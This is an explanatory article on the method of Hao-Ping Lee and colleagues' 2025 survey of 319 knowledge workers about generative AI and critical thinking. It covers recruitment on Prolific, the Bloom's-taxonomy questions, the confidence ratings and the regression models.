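# The method of Hao-Ping Lee's 2025 survey on generative AI and critical thinking

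## What the study asked, whom it asked and how it gathered 936 examples

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* is a survey study by Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and six researchers at Microsoft Research, including Advait Sarkar. It appeared in spring 2025 at CHI, a large academic conference on human-computer interaction. It examines how people think at work when they use generative AI (GenAI), meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images from a user's request. The participants were 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, such as programmers or teachers. Each described three real cases, or "examples", of using GenAI at work and answered the same questions about every one. After the researchers cleaned the data, 936 examples remained. The main unit of analysis is the example rather than the person.

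Lee and colleagues posed two research questions. The first is when and how knowledge workers perceive themselves to be thinking critically while they use GenAI. The second is when and why they perceive critical thinking to take more or less effort because of it. The researchers considered critical thinking, as a purely mental event, hard for people to observe in themselves and report, so they asked about its "enaction", meaning actions that show it, such as checking a claim against another source. The data are self-reported, and nobody observed the participants at work.

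### Why the authors asked about real work

Instead of a survey, the researchers could have run a laboratory experiment in which everybody did the same task, half of them with ChatGPT, and compared the results. Such studies existed, but according to the paper they typically covered narrow domains and small samples, while much of the research on GenAI and thinking skills dealt with students.

The evidence that had raised the worry about work also had a problem. People with access to GenAI tend to produce a less varied set of results for the same task than people without it, a pattern called "mechanised convergence". This can be read as a sign that they are thinking less critically. Lee and colleagues reasonably call variety of output a flawed stand-in for critical thinking, because a worker who uses GenAI's text unchanged may have read it closely and decided that it was fine. The finished document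 looks the same either way, so researchers have to ask the worker.

The researchers also lacked a list of the activities that professionals consider to need critical thinking. Without one, any choice of laboratory task would have been a guess. A survey across many jobs could supply the list, but with less control. The study had no comparison group working without GenAI, so participants had to compare working with and without it from memory.

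### Recruitment, and the sample it produced

Lee and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where researchers find and pay people to take part in studies. Participants had to be fluent in English and say that they used GenAI at work at least once a week. They spent 43 minutes on average (standard deviation 23 minutes) and received £10 each, or about £14 an hour.

Those two conditions are the only entry requirements that Lee and colleagues report. They do not describe a separate check that participants were knowledge workers, and the questionnaire's occupation options ranged from computing to construction and food preparation. In practice, a knowledge worker in this study is a person on Prolific who reported using GenAI at work every week.

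Lee and colleagues received 333 responses and excluded 14 because the written answers showed little effort, which left 319. They do not give the rule they used to judge effort. A repeat of the study would benefit from writing one down before looking at the data.

About 72% of participants were under 35, and only seven were 55 or over. They could name more than one tool they used at work, and 97% named ChatGPT. The next most common was the Microsoft Copilot website, at 23%. Readers can therefore mostly take "GenAI" in the findings to mean ChatGPT.

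Only 37% of participants came from the five most common countries, which were the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, South Africa and Poland. No single country dominates the sample, which is a strength and is rare in this kind of research. But the largest national group had 37 people, so the groups are too small to compare countries, and the sample does not represent any country's workforce.

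The weekly-use rule creates the most serious gap, because it excludes people who never took up GenAI and people who tried it and gave it up. For example, an accountant might let ChatGPT draft reports for a month, find that checking them takes longer than writing them, and stop. The second research question is about this kind of experience, but the accountant could not have taken part. Leaving out such cases probably tilts the effort ratings towards "less effort", by an unknown amount.

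Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased towards younger, more technologically skilled people who use GenAI regularly, and that it may miss the experience of older or less technical professionals. They also note that an English-only survey excludes people who do not speak English and provides little information about work in several languages. They chose English because the research team had to read and code all the answers.

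The survey collected examples from a wider range of work than an experiment built around one task could have. The largest occupational group, computing and mathematics, made up less than a fifth of the sample, followed by arts and media, office support, and business and finance. The people in the written answers include a nurse preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients, a lawyer looking for relevant statutes and a teacher who needed a picture about hand washing.

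### The questionnaire, in order

Participants began with a short introduction to critical thinking when using GenAI, with illustrations such as checking the tone of a generated email. They then thought of three examples of using GenAI in their own work, ideally one each for creation, information and advice.

These three task types come from *How Knowledge Workers Use and Want to Use LLMs* by Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 216 employees of a large technology company in the summer of 2023 and grouped their descriptions. Creation means producing something new, whether usable text, usable code or just an idea. Information covers searching, learning about a topic, summarising and analysing. Advice covers improving existing work, getting guidance on a decision and checking work against a set of rules.

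The three types came up in random order. A participant with no experience of one type could skip it and give a second example of another. For each example the appendix of Lee and colleagues lists the questions in this order:

1. The participant describes the task: the aim, the tool and the way of using it, including prompts. The instructions suggest looking at one's chat history, or writing a rough equivalent of a forgotten prompt.
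2. The participant picks the description that best fits the task from a list based on Brachman and colleagues' finer categories.
3. Next come six ratings of perceived effort, one for each activity in Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of learning goals. The scale runs from much less effort (−2) to much more (+2) than without GenAI, with "N/A" for an activity that has no bearing on the task. Participants explain in writing why any activity took more effort or less.
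4. Only now does the participant answer yes or no on whether they did any critical thinking in this task. This answer is the measure of perceived enaction. A "yes" leads to questions about what they did, why, and what got in the way; a "no" leads to questions about what prevented it.
5. The participant gives reasons for using GenAI here and says whether they would like it to automate the task entirely.
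6. Three confidence ratings from 1 to 5 close the example: confidence in doing the task without GenAI, in GenAI's ability to do it, and in evaluating what GenAI produces.

After the third example, participants answered personal questions about their tools, age, gender, country and job, then responded to statements about their habit of reflecting on work and their general trust in GenAI.

One example could require five written answers, so a conscientious participant might write fifteen for three examples. Putting the task types in random order spreads tiredness about equally across creation, information and advice, but a participant's third example may still be less detailed than the first.

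The order of questions within each example also matters, because Lee and colleagues do not report varying it. Every participant rated effort before deciding whether any critical thinking had taken place, and rated confidence after both. Somebody who has just written a paragraph about catching ChatGPT in an error may well give it a lower confidence score than they would have before writing it. A replication could easily test for this by asking half the participants for their confidence ratings first.

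### From 957 examples to 936

The 319 participants gave three examples each, for a total of 957. Lee and colleagues removed 11 that were too vague to analyse, such as "To build my portfolio", and another 11 that were duplicates or did not involve GenAI. That should leave 935, but they report 936, and their breakdown by type also adds up to 936: 374 examples of creation, 303 of information and 259 of advice. Perhaps one example belonged to both groups of removed examples. They do not explain the difference, but a single example could hardly change any result.

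The researchers asked each participant for one example of each type, so perfect compliance would have produced 319 of each before cleaning. The actual counts differ because people substituted one type for another, and because the final label came from the category they picked for the example. The breakdown therefore mainly reflects the request. It suggests that advice may have been the hardest type to supply, but it does not show that 40% of GenAI use at work is creation.

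In a later survey, *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work*, Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues (2025) returned to the same company in autumn 2024 and asked 107 employees to tick every kind of use that applied to them. Employees chose information tasks most often, and they chose advice less often than creation. The survey covered only one company and asked about habits rather than single tasks, so it cannot correct the figures from Lee's survey, but it does show how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

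The same caution applies to every share of examples in the paper. Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%, but this doesn't measure how often people think critically when they use GenAI. An office worker who has ChatGPT polish twenty emails a day and asks it for advice once a month would ideally contribute one example of each. People also chose which examples to share, and a task that demanded some thought is probably easier to remember than a routine one. If so, 59% is too high for everyday use, but the survey can't be used to check this. The problem has less effect on comparisons between examples, such as whether critical thinking is less common where confidence in GenAI is higher.

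The task types are also dated. In 2023 Brachman and colleagues found a fourth type, automation, in which software completes a task with little or no human effort. Employees only hoped for it then, and Lee's team used the nine finer categories that described current use, which did not include automation. By autumn 2024 several employees in Brachman and colleagues' second survey said that they already used GenAI this way, and nearly 70% wanted to. Since then workplace AI has moved towards agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, 16% belonged to an advanced group that uses agents for multi-step work.

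Lee and colleagues expected this kind of change. They list as a limitation that the tools constantly change, and say they chose broad task types because these would stay relatively stable. Most of their examples describe a person typing requests to a chatbot and reading the replies. A replication today would need a category for work that the person hands over entirely to the AI.

### Could a chatbot have written some of the answers?

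When a study pays people online for written answers, some may use a chatbot to write them. This study recruited people who use such tools every week and asked them to write a lot. There is no evidence that any of them did this, so the best guide is other researchers' measurements of chatbot use on similar platforms.

Estimates of how many online participants use AI to answer surveys vary widely, and the high ones come from the loosest measures. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is an upper limit on AI use, since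 people also copy and paste for reasons unrelated to AI.

Closer checks have found lower rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and checked by hand whether each suspicious answer could have come from the keys pressed. About 9% had submitted text consistent with AI help or some other outside source, despite measures to deter it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged four of 50 participants (8%) in a five-minute Prolific survey and one of 50 (2%) in a ten-minute one. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's rival platform, the figure for the five-minute survey was 84%, so the choice of Prolific helped.

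*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. AI help was rare and concentrated, although the submissions that contained it were routinely approved. These users are also the group most like Lee's participants, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

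A reasonable guess for an ordinary Prolific survey is therefore well under one participant in ten. Lee's survey was longer than usual, at 43 minutes. Xu and Malkin saw no increase in the longer version of their survey, but it lasted only ten minutes, and they suspect that very long surveys with many compulsory written answers would tempt even well-meaning people.

If some participants did use a chatbot, removing the 14 low-effort responses would probably not have caught them, because the answers that Xu and Malkin suspected look like the work of a careful participant. Those answers were longer than the rest, with a median of 31 words against 12 on one question, and mentioned four themes, compared with one in other people's answers. Lee's team later counted how many participants mentioned each theme, so a few such answers could raise several counts at once.

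Xu and Malkin advise researchers to record keystrokes and pasted text. That method needs adapting for this questionnaire because the first question invites people to open their chat history and report their prompts, so an honest participant may well paste something from ChatGPT. Logging each text box separately would let researchers tell this apart from a pasted explanation of why someone thought critically.

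Anyone running the survey now would also have to deal with AI agents that can complete a whole questionnaire on their own, though these still seem uncommon on most platforms. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine such agents on a survey with many traps for detecting AI. No single trap reliably caught them all, and the agents differed most clearly from people in their free-text answers.

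## How critical thinking was turned into survey questions

Lee and colleagues asked about enacting critical thinking, so they risked missing thinking that leads to no action. For example, the data may not capture the thinking of a worker who reads GenAI's text closely and then uses it unchanged.

The questionnaire asks about mental events as well as actions, though. The yes-or-no question behind "perceived enaction" asks whether participants did any "reflective/critical thinking", and its example is reflecting on one's use of the tool and its outputs. Actions such as checking a textbook appear only in the follow-up questions for people who said yes. "Perceived critical thinking" would be a more accurate name for what the question measures.

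### Why Bloom's taxonomy

To ask about effort, Lee and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy as their list of the activities that make up critical thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking*, a group of American college examiners set out in 1948 to develop such classifications because they wanted a common vocabulary for discussing test questions. The taxonomy that Benjamin Bloom and others produced has six levels, and students supposedly have to master the lower ones before the higher. The survey replaced Bloom's terms with plain labels, each followed by a short description.

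| Bloom's level | Label in the survey | What the activity involves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recall | Recognising or remembering facts, terms and basic concepts |
| Comprehension | Organising/translating ideas | Summarising, describing and stating the main ideas |
| Application | Problem solving | Using existing knowledge on a problem in a new situation |
| Analysis | Breaking down a problem | Taking information apart, relating the parts, making inferences, finding evidence |
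| Synthesis | Putting together ideas | Combining separate pieces into a new structure or meaning |
| Evaluation | Evaluating and quality checking | Judging information, ideas or work against criteria |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about how to define critical thinking, and they give two main reasons for using Bloom's taxonomy. First, it is one of the oldest frameworks, is widely used in education, and has withstood severe criticism. Second, it is short. The best-known of the more detailed schemes, by Richard Paul and Linda Elder, has eight elements of thought, ten intellectual standards and eight intellectual virtues. Rating all 26 for three examples would have required 78 ratings per participant, compared with 18 for Bloom's taxonomy.

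The practical reason is convincing because the survey already took 43 minutes. The taxonomy's wide use is a weaker reason, because even if teachers find it useful for planning lessons and exams, that is little evidence that it captures how an accountant or a programmer thinks at work.

### One task, two measures

The study measures critical thinking in two separate ways. Participants gave six effort ratings under the opening line "Did GenAI make your work easier or harder?" They also answered yes or no to whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" when doing the task with the tool.

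The nurse who made a leaflet for diabetic patients shows how the ratings and the question about critical thinking work. She had ChatGPT write the text for newly diagnosed patients, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. The paper doesn't give her ratings, so these are invented. She might rate both recall and organising ideas −2, because ChatGPT supplied the facts and put them in order. Problem solving and putting together ideas might each get −1. She could find breaking down a problem irrelevant to a leaflet and pick "N/A". But she rates quality checking +1, because she had to compare ChatGPT's text with the guidelines line by line, when she could have written her own leaflet straight from them. She also answers yes to the question about critical thinking because of that check.

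A colleague of hers might print a similar leaflet without reading it. He would rate the effort of quality checking −2, or perhaps "N/A", and answer no when asked about critical thinking. But his answers to the other five effort questions could be identical to hers, although only she thought about what she was giving to patients.

The ratings also measure a change in effort, not an amount. Somebody who used to spend two hours checking a report and now spends one would answer "less effort", while somebody who used to glance at it and now reads it once would answer "more", even though the first person still does more checking. Lee and colleagues recognise that "less effort" could mean that GenAI helps people do the same thinking, that it does the thinking for them, or that they think less. Participants may also have been rating the effort of the whole task.

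### What participants answered

In these figures from Lee and colleagues, far more of the effort ratings are "less" than "more". The figures combine "much less" with "less" and "much more" with "more".

| Activity | Examples with a rating | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 782 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension | 849 | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application | 768 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
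| Analysis | 753 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis | 825 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | 764 | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation is the exception, with the smallest share of "less effort" answers and by far the most "more effort" answers (120 out of 764, while no other activity has more than 43). This makes sense because GenAI's output is something new for people to evaluate. Even so, participants' examples in which evaluation took less effort outnumbered those in which it took more by over three to one.

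About 170 examples, almost one in five, have no rating for evaluation, presumably in nearly all cases because the participant chose "N/A". This is odd, since quality matters in nearly all work tasks. Some participants may have used "N/A" to say that they did no checking. If so, the evaluation figures leave out some of the people who matter most to the study. A separate option for "I didn't do this" would have shown whether this happened.

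### Does the taxonomy define critical thinking?

Bloom and his co-authors grouped the five levels of their taxonomy above knowledge as "intellectual abilities and skills", and remarked that other people called the same thing critical thinking, reflective thinking or problem solving. They left out knowledge, by which they meant remembering information, so even their account excludes one of the six activities that Lee and colleagues associate with critical thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter and places critical thinking skills only in the top three levels: analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

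Leaving out the lower three levels would not change the results much, since analysis and synthesis have about the same share of "less effort" answers as the levels below them. Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education who spent decades defining critical thinking, raised more basic objections to Bloom's taxonomy. He liked that it has five categories for thinking and only one for recall, but in 1981 he pointed out that the categories have no criteria that apply across subjects. Analysis in chemistry is so different from analysis in literature that he saw little point in teaching it as one general skill. He also doubted the order of the higher levels, because spotting a logical fallacy hardly seems more complex than organising ideas in writing.

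The doubt about order matters little here, because Lee and colleagues analyse each activity separately and never rely on one being higher than another. The lack of common criteria is a problem, because the survey covers so many jobs. A programmer may take "breaking down a problem" to mean finding the faulty line, while a lawyer may take it to mean separating the legal issues in a case, yet both ratings go into the same 72% figure.

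Ennis defines critical thinking as "reasonable reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe ...", but neither of the study's measures tests whether participants' thinking was reasonable. For example, a participant who checked ChatGPT's claims on an unreliable website could truthfully report putting more effort into evaluation and answer yes when asked about critical thinking.

A 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy also treats critical thinking and problem solving as activities that draw on several levels at once. Thinking critically about an issue might require knowing some concepts, analyzing the issue and evaluating different views. On this account, recall can contribute to critical thinking, but less effort spent on recall doesn't mean less critical thinking. The survey also uses "problem solving" as the label for application alone, which fits poorly with both the revision and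 Bloom's original remark.

Richard Paul, whose scheme the researchers did not choose, also criticised Bloom's taxonomy. In an article from his archives, *Bloom's Taxonomy and Critical Thinking Instruction* (Paul, 2023), he credits Bloom with analysing the processes of thought and how they relate, but objects to using "knowledge" to mean only recall. The survey happens to avoid this problem because participants saw the word "recall".

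### What the questions ask, word for word

The effort question is about activities in the task and doesn't include the term "critical thinking". A marketer who answers that recall took much less effort probably means that ChatGPT fetched the facts. Lee and colleagues describe the answers as perceived effort in critical thinking activities, but that link comes from the researchers and the taxonomy, not from the participants' answers to this question. The 72% for knowledge is most safely read as meaning that, in most examples, people found it easier to get facts.

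Several of the descriptions also cover more than one activity. Under "breaking down a problem", participants gave a single rating for dividing information into parts, identifying causes, making inferences and finding evidence. GenAI could easily make it simpler to divide information into parts but harder to find evidence, since it sometimes invents sources. A participant who experienced both effects might well answer "about the same", which would hide them.

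The yes-or-no question has the opposite problem. It mentions critical thinking explicitly but sets a very low bar, because participants could answer yes if they had "ever" done "any". Someone who uses ChatGPT for the same weekly report all year could answer yes because of one occasion. The question also treats reflective and critical thinking as the same, although Lee and colleagues note elsewhere that not all scholars do.

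Participants answered "no" for 381 examples, or 41%, even though a "yes" was easy to justify and "no" was a slightly embarrassing answer. They probably read the question more strictly than its wording requires, taking it to mean thinking that was worth mentioning. How strictly each person read it is unknown, so there is no clear threshold for what counted as a "yes" in the other 59%.

People who said yes then saw a list of tactics and ticked the ones they had used. The list also follows Bloom's six levels but defines them differently. Recall is part of doing the task in the effort question, but in the list it means checking facts in GenAI's output, for example by looking up the dates in a summary of a historical event. Similarly, synthesis changes from putting ideas together to assessing how well GenAI put them together. The two sets of answers therefore describe different activities, even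 where they share a level of the taxonomy.

### Did the introduction shape the answers?

The survey's introduction gave examples of critical thinking at various levels of Bloom's taxonomy, including checking the tone of an email, verifying that code is accurate, and looking for possible bias in insights drawn from data. Lee and colleagues call the use of such examples "cognitive priming", which means bringing an idea to people's minds so that they recognise it more readily later.

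All three examples involve checking something that already exists, rather than working out what one wants before opening ChatGPT or deciding that a task is better done without it. Participants may have concluded from them that critical thinking with GenAI means checking its output, and the example in the yes-or-no question would have strengthened that impression. The paper reports that participants saw critical thinking mainly as a way to ensure the quality of AI responses, along with using the tools intentionally. That finding may partly reflect the survey's own definition of critical thinking.

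Lee and colleagues say they included the examples to make participants aware of the various dimensions of critical thinking and keep them from understanding it too narrowly. This is plausible, since without any introduction participants would have used their own definitions, and many might not have counted a quick check of an email's tone. Some written answers also went beyond the examples. Thirty participants described writing or revising a prompt as critical thinking, and six described forming a goal. But 125 described checking output against objective criteria. This could be because checking is the most common form of critical thinking with GenAI, or because the survey had primed people to look for it.

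The effect on the 59% is just as hard to judge. Examples of everyday checks probably led some people to say yes who would otherwise have said no, but people who did their main thinking before using GenAI may have been less likely to count it. Researchers could test this in the survey by showing half the participants examples of checking and the other half examples of planning, then comparing their answers.

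### Single questions and a tested scale

In *THE GOAL*, a short position paper for a 2025 workshop, Sergeeva and Sergeeva criticise how AI research measures critical thinking, and cite Lee's survey as an example of relying on self-reports. They argue that critical thinking is a process, but researchers usually measure something else. One common substitute is whether people end up believing a true statement, which a chatbot could achieve through lies and persuasive tricks without anyone thinking critically. Standard tests of critical thinking also have problems. Multiple-choice questions may not capture reasoning, essay marking is subjective, and experts dispute how far the scores relate to everyday thinking.

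They object that self-reports depend on each person's own definition of critical thinking, so a rise in reported critical thinking needn't mean that anybody thinks differently. They compare this to memory research, where older people report no more memory and attention failures than younger people, and sometimes fewer, but do worse on laboratory memory tests. They also cite work that found almost no correlation between being open to critical thinking and being good at it.

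Sergeeva and Sergeeva ask for a measure that captures intermediate steps as well as the outcome and doesn't rely only on self-reported change. Lee's survey doesn't judge people by the end result, but its effort ratings are the kind of self-reported change they warn about. Their paper doesn't offer a measure that meets these requirements, and it is mainly about testing tools meant to improve people's thinking. Lee's team tested no such tool. Differences in people's personal definitions matter less when comparing several examples from one person, provided that the person keeps to the same definition throughout.

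A more thoroughly tested questionnaire now exists. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, first released in December 2025, developed a 13-item scale over six studies with 1,341 participants. They began with 90 statements adapted from three existing measures of critical thinking, and experts among the authors picked the best 30. Then 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore sorted the statements by topic over four rounds, which led to rewording and left 27. The team gave these to 270 American adults on Prolific and looked at which statements people tended to answer alike. Of the five dimensions they had planned, three survived:

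- Verification is the habit of checking AI content and its sources, with statements such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable".
- Motivation is the wish to understand how AI produces its answers.
- Reflection concerns the wider effects of AI, such as its ethical problems and its impact on the environment.

Two further American samples, of 376 and 290 people, confirmed this structure. Scores had practically no correlation (0.01) with a measure of people's tendency to present themselves in a good light, which is reassuring because the flattering answers on this topic are obvious. Scores did not predict performance on trick puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. But in the last study, 191 people judged 12 statements in a chatbot as true or false, and those with higher scores were more accurate. This shows some connection between the scale and behaviour, which nobody has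 shown for Lee's questions.

Lee's team could not have used the scale because it appeared after their survey. It also would not have replaced their questions, because it measures general habits and they needed to know what happened in a particular task. For example, knowing a nurse's thoughts about AI and the environment would not have shown them whether she checked a leaflet.

The scale does help show the limits of using a single question. In the American sample of 376, the three dimensions correlated only moderately, at 0.45 to 0.49, so many people check AI's claims without reflecting much on its wider effects, or the reverse. A single yes-or-no question doesn't separate these groups. When Lau and colleagues had 122 people in Singapore answer again after two weeks, agreement between their first and second answers was 0.65 for the total score (1 would be perfect), but ranged from 0.36 to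 0.64 for individual items. Those items ask about habits, so the figures may not apply to questions about a specific event, but Lee and colleagues report no repeat test of their own.

Adding all 13 statements to each example would make a long survey much longer. A simpler improvement would be to keep the yes-or-no question and then ask everyone two or three questions about specific actions, such as whether they opened another source or changed the text before using it. Participants would need to guess less about what counts as critical thinking, and researchers could check some of the answers against participants' chat history.

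## The confidence ratings and the statistical models

Participants finished each example by rating three kinds of confidence, from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident"). Lee and colleagues used these ratings to look for patterns in when people report critical thinking, and in when GenAI makes it feel like more or less effort. The ratings were:

- Confidence in self: "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?"
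- Confidence in AI: "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?"
- Confidence in evaluation: how confident participants were "in evaluating the output that AI produces for this task", in the course of their normal work and given its demands on time and resources.

The researchers asked for ratings on every example because a person's answers can vary by task. A lawyer may trust ChatGPT to tidy up an email but not to find statutes, and she may be good at judging legal advice but bad at judging computer code. A single rating per person would hide these differences. Earlier research had also suggested that people's confidence in themselves and in AI affects how much they rely on AI.

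*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the survey, compares a person using GenAI to a manager who has to decide which jobs to give a team and then judge the results. GenAI users likewise need a realistic idea of how well they would do a task with and without it, and of how well they can judge its output. The survey's three confidence questions cover much the same judgments.

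The evaluation question is the hardest to interpret because it combines ability with opportunity. A pharmacist who could check every line of a leaflet in an afternoon, but has only five minutes, should give a low rating, and so should someone who knows nothing about medicine. A low rating therefore doesn't show whether the person lacks time or training.

### Two attitudes measured once per person

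After the third example, participants rated their agreement with ten general statements, again from 1 to 5. Four of these, which measure reflection at work, come from a questionnaire on reflective thinking that David Kember and others published in 2000. For example, participants rated whether they like to look back over their work and think of other ways to do it. Lee and colleagues use the score from these four statements as a rough measure of a person's disposition to think critically.

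The other six measure trust in GenAI. The researchers took them from a scale of people's general readiness to trust technology and replaced the word "technology" with "GenAI". They include "GenAI is reliable" and the negatively worded "I don't trust the information I get from GenAI".

Trust in GenAI is different from confidence in AI, since someone can be wary of ChatGPT in general and still rate their confidence in it 5 out of 5 for correcting spelling. The trust scale isn't purely about trust, because one of its statements is "I rely on GenAI", and an office worker with too many deadlines might agree with that while trusting GenAI very little.

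### Seven models with the same predictors

Lee and colleagues fitted seven regression models, which estimate how an outcome varies with each of several predictors while holding the others constant. They used a logistic regression, the standard choice for an outcome with two values, for the yes-or-no answer about critical thinking. They used six linear regressions for the effort ratings, one for each activity in Bloom's taxonomy.

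Every model had the same 14 predictors. Five were the confidence ratings and the reflection and trust scores. The other nine covered task type (two), gender (two), age group (four) and whether the participant's occupation was at high risk of automation (one). Each categorical variable had one fewer predictor than categories because its most common category was the baseline. The baseline for task type was creation, so the models compared advice and information tasks with creation tasks.

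All seven are random-intercept models, which give each participant their own baseline. For the yes-or-no answer, the equation looks like this:

log-odds of "yes" = *b*₀ + *u*ᵢ + *b*₁ × confidence in self + *b*₂ × confidence in AI + …

Here *b*₀ is the overall baseline and *u*ᵢ is how far participant *i* is above or below it. Some people would probably say yes about almost any task. Three yeses from one such person are weaker evidence than three from different people, but without *u*ᵢ the researchers would have counted them equally.

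The study collected 936 examples, but the yes-or-no model uses 930. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the missing six may be the three examples each from the two participants who preferred not to state their gender. The effort models use between 753 and 849 examples because participants could answer "N/A".

### When people reported critical thinking

Confidence in AI had a strong negative relationship with critical thinking, while confidence in self and confidence in evaluation had positive ones. The p-value in the last column, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none.

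| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of "yes" multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Confidence in self, per point | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.026 |
| Confidence in evaluation, per point | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| Reflection at work, per standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in GenAI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.967 |

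A logistic coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient for confidence in AI is −0.69, and e^−0.69 is about 0.50, so one more point of confidence halves the odds of a "yes". If a participant has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking in a task, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Halving them gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. A participant who starts at 90% would drop only to about 82%, because halving the odds changes the probability less when it is near 0% or 100%.

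These figures apply to a participant with a given baseline. Across a whole workforce, where baselines differ, the average drop would be somewhat smaller.

The reflection coefficient of 0.52 isn't directly comparable with the confidence coefficients because they use different units. The researchers converted the reflection and trust scores into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, but left confidence in points. Without knowing how widely the confidence ratings varied, readers can't tell whether reflection or confidence in self matters more.

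Task type made no significant difference. The coefficients were 0.12 for advice and 0.32 for information, with corrected p-values of 0.829 and 0.364. These results don't show that the task types are alike, since a true coefficient of 0.32 would raise the odds by about 38%, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to show how uncertain the estimate is. Gender, age and occupation also had no significant relationship with the answer, but this is very weak evidence about the smallest groups, because only five participants were non-binary and seven were 55 or over.

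### When critical thinking felt like less effort

In the effort models, a negative coefficient means that a higher score goes with less perceived effort. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after correction.

| Activity | Confidence in AI | Confidence in self | Confidence in evaluation | Trust in GenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −0.11* | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.12* |
| Comprehension | −0.13* | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
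| Application | −0.09 | 0.08* | −0.06 | −0.17* |
| Analysis | −0.15* | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.12* |
| Synthesis | −0.12* | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Evaluation | −0.23* | 0.10* | −0.01 | −0.24* |

Confidence in AI was a significant predictor of the effort rating for five of the six activities, and confidence in self for two. The relationships are modest. Even for evaluation, where confidence in AI had its largest coefficient, raising that confidence from 2 to 5 would lower the predicted effort rating by 0.69, less than one step on the five-step scale.

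Reflection at work was a good predictor of the yes-or-no answer but had no significant relationship with effort for any activity. Trust in GenAI didn't predict the yes-or-no answer, but it was significant in four of the effort models. Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in AI for the particular task may already have captured whatever trust would have added to the yes-or-no model. This is possible, but those four effort models also included confidence in AI, so the two measures don't always overlap that much.

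The paper gives conditional R² values of 0.32 to 0.44 for the effort models. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, and the conditional version includes the variation explained by participants' individual baselines. Even at 0.44, much of the explained variation may therefore come from some people giving lower ratings than others, rather than from confidence, trust and the other predictors.

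### Correcting for 98 tests

Fourteen predictors in seven models make 98 tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If none of the relationships were real, about five of the 98 would still be significant by chance (98 × 0.05 = 4.9).

To deal with this, Lee and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks all the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / 98. The limit is about 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and about 0.005 for the tenth. The result with the largest p-value that is within its limit counts as significant, as does every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the significant results should be false alarms.

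Fifteen results passed, four for the yes-or-no answer and eleven for effort. The limit for the fifteenth is 0.05 × 15/98, or about 0.0077, which is consistent with the paper's reported cut-off of 0.007. The researchers had already adjusted the p-values in the paper's main table, so the threshold for those values is 0.05. Comparing them with 0.007 would apply the correction twice and wrongly rule out most of the findings.

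The correction also explains why application seems to be an exception for confidence in AI. Its coefficient of −0.09 is close to the −0.11 for knowledge, but its corrected p-value is 0.128. Working backwards through the ranking gives an original p-value of about 0.03, which would have been significant if it had been the only test. The significant results for the other five activities are therefore poor evidence that application differs from them.

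### What the models cannot show

Confidence in AI may make people think less critically, but thinking critically may also lower their confidence, because people discover ChatGPT's mistakes by checking its output. Asking for the confidence ratings first instead of last would only partly rule this out, since checking could already have changed people's confidence while they worked. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change people's confidence in an experiment and then observe what they do.

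The task itself could also explain part of the relationship. Correcting the spelling in a short email is easy for ChatGPT and needs little thought from anyone, so a participant would report high confidence in AI and answer "no" to the question about critical thinking even if neither caused the other. The models include the type of task but not its difficulty or importance. Lee and colleagues mention that future work could add task difficulty and skill.

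The paper also doesn't separate differences between people from differences between one person's tasks. Suppose Ann rates her confidence in ChatGPT at 5 for all three of her tasks and reports no critical thinking, while Ben rates his at 2 each time and always reports some. Cara reports no critical thinking for one task, where her confidence is 5, and some for the other two, where it is 2. The difference between Ann and Ben could reflect their personalities or their ideas of what counts as critical thinking. Cara's answers are better evidence that confidence in ChatGPT for a particular task matters, because she is presumably using the same definition throughout. Both patterns make the coefficient more negative, and a random intercept alone doesn't separate them. The researchers could separate them using their existing data by adding each participant's average confidence as a predictor.

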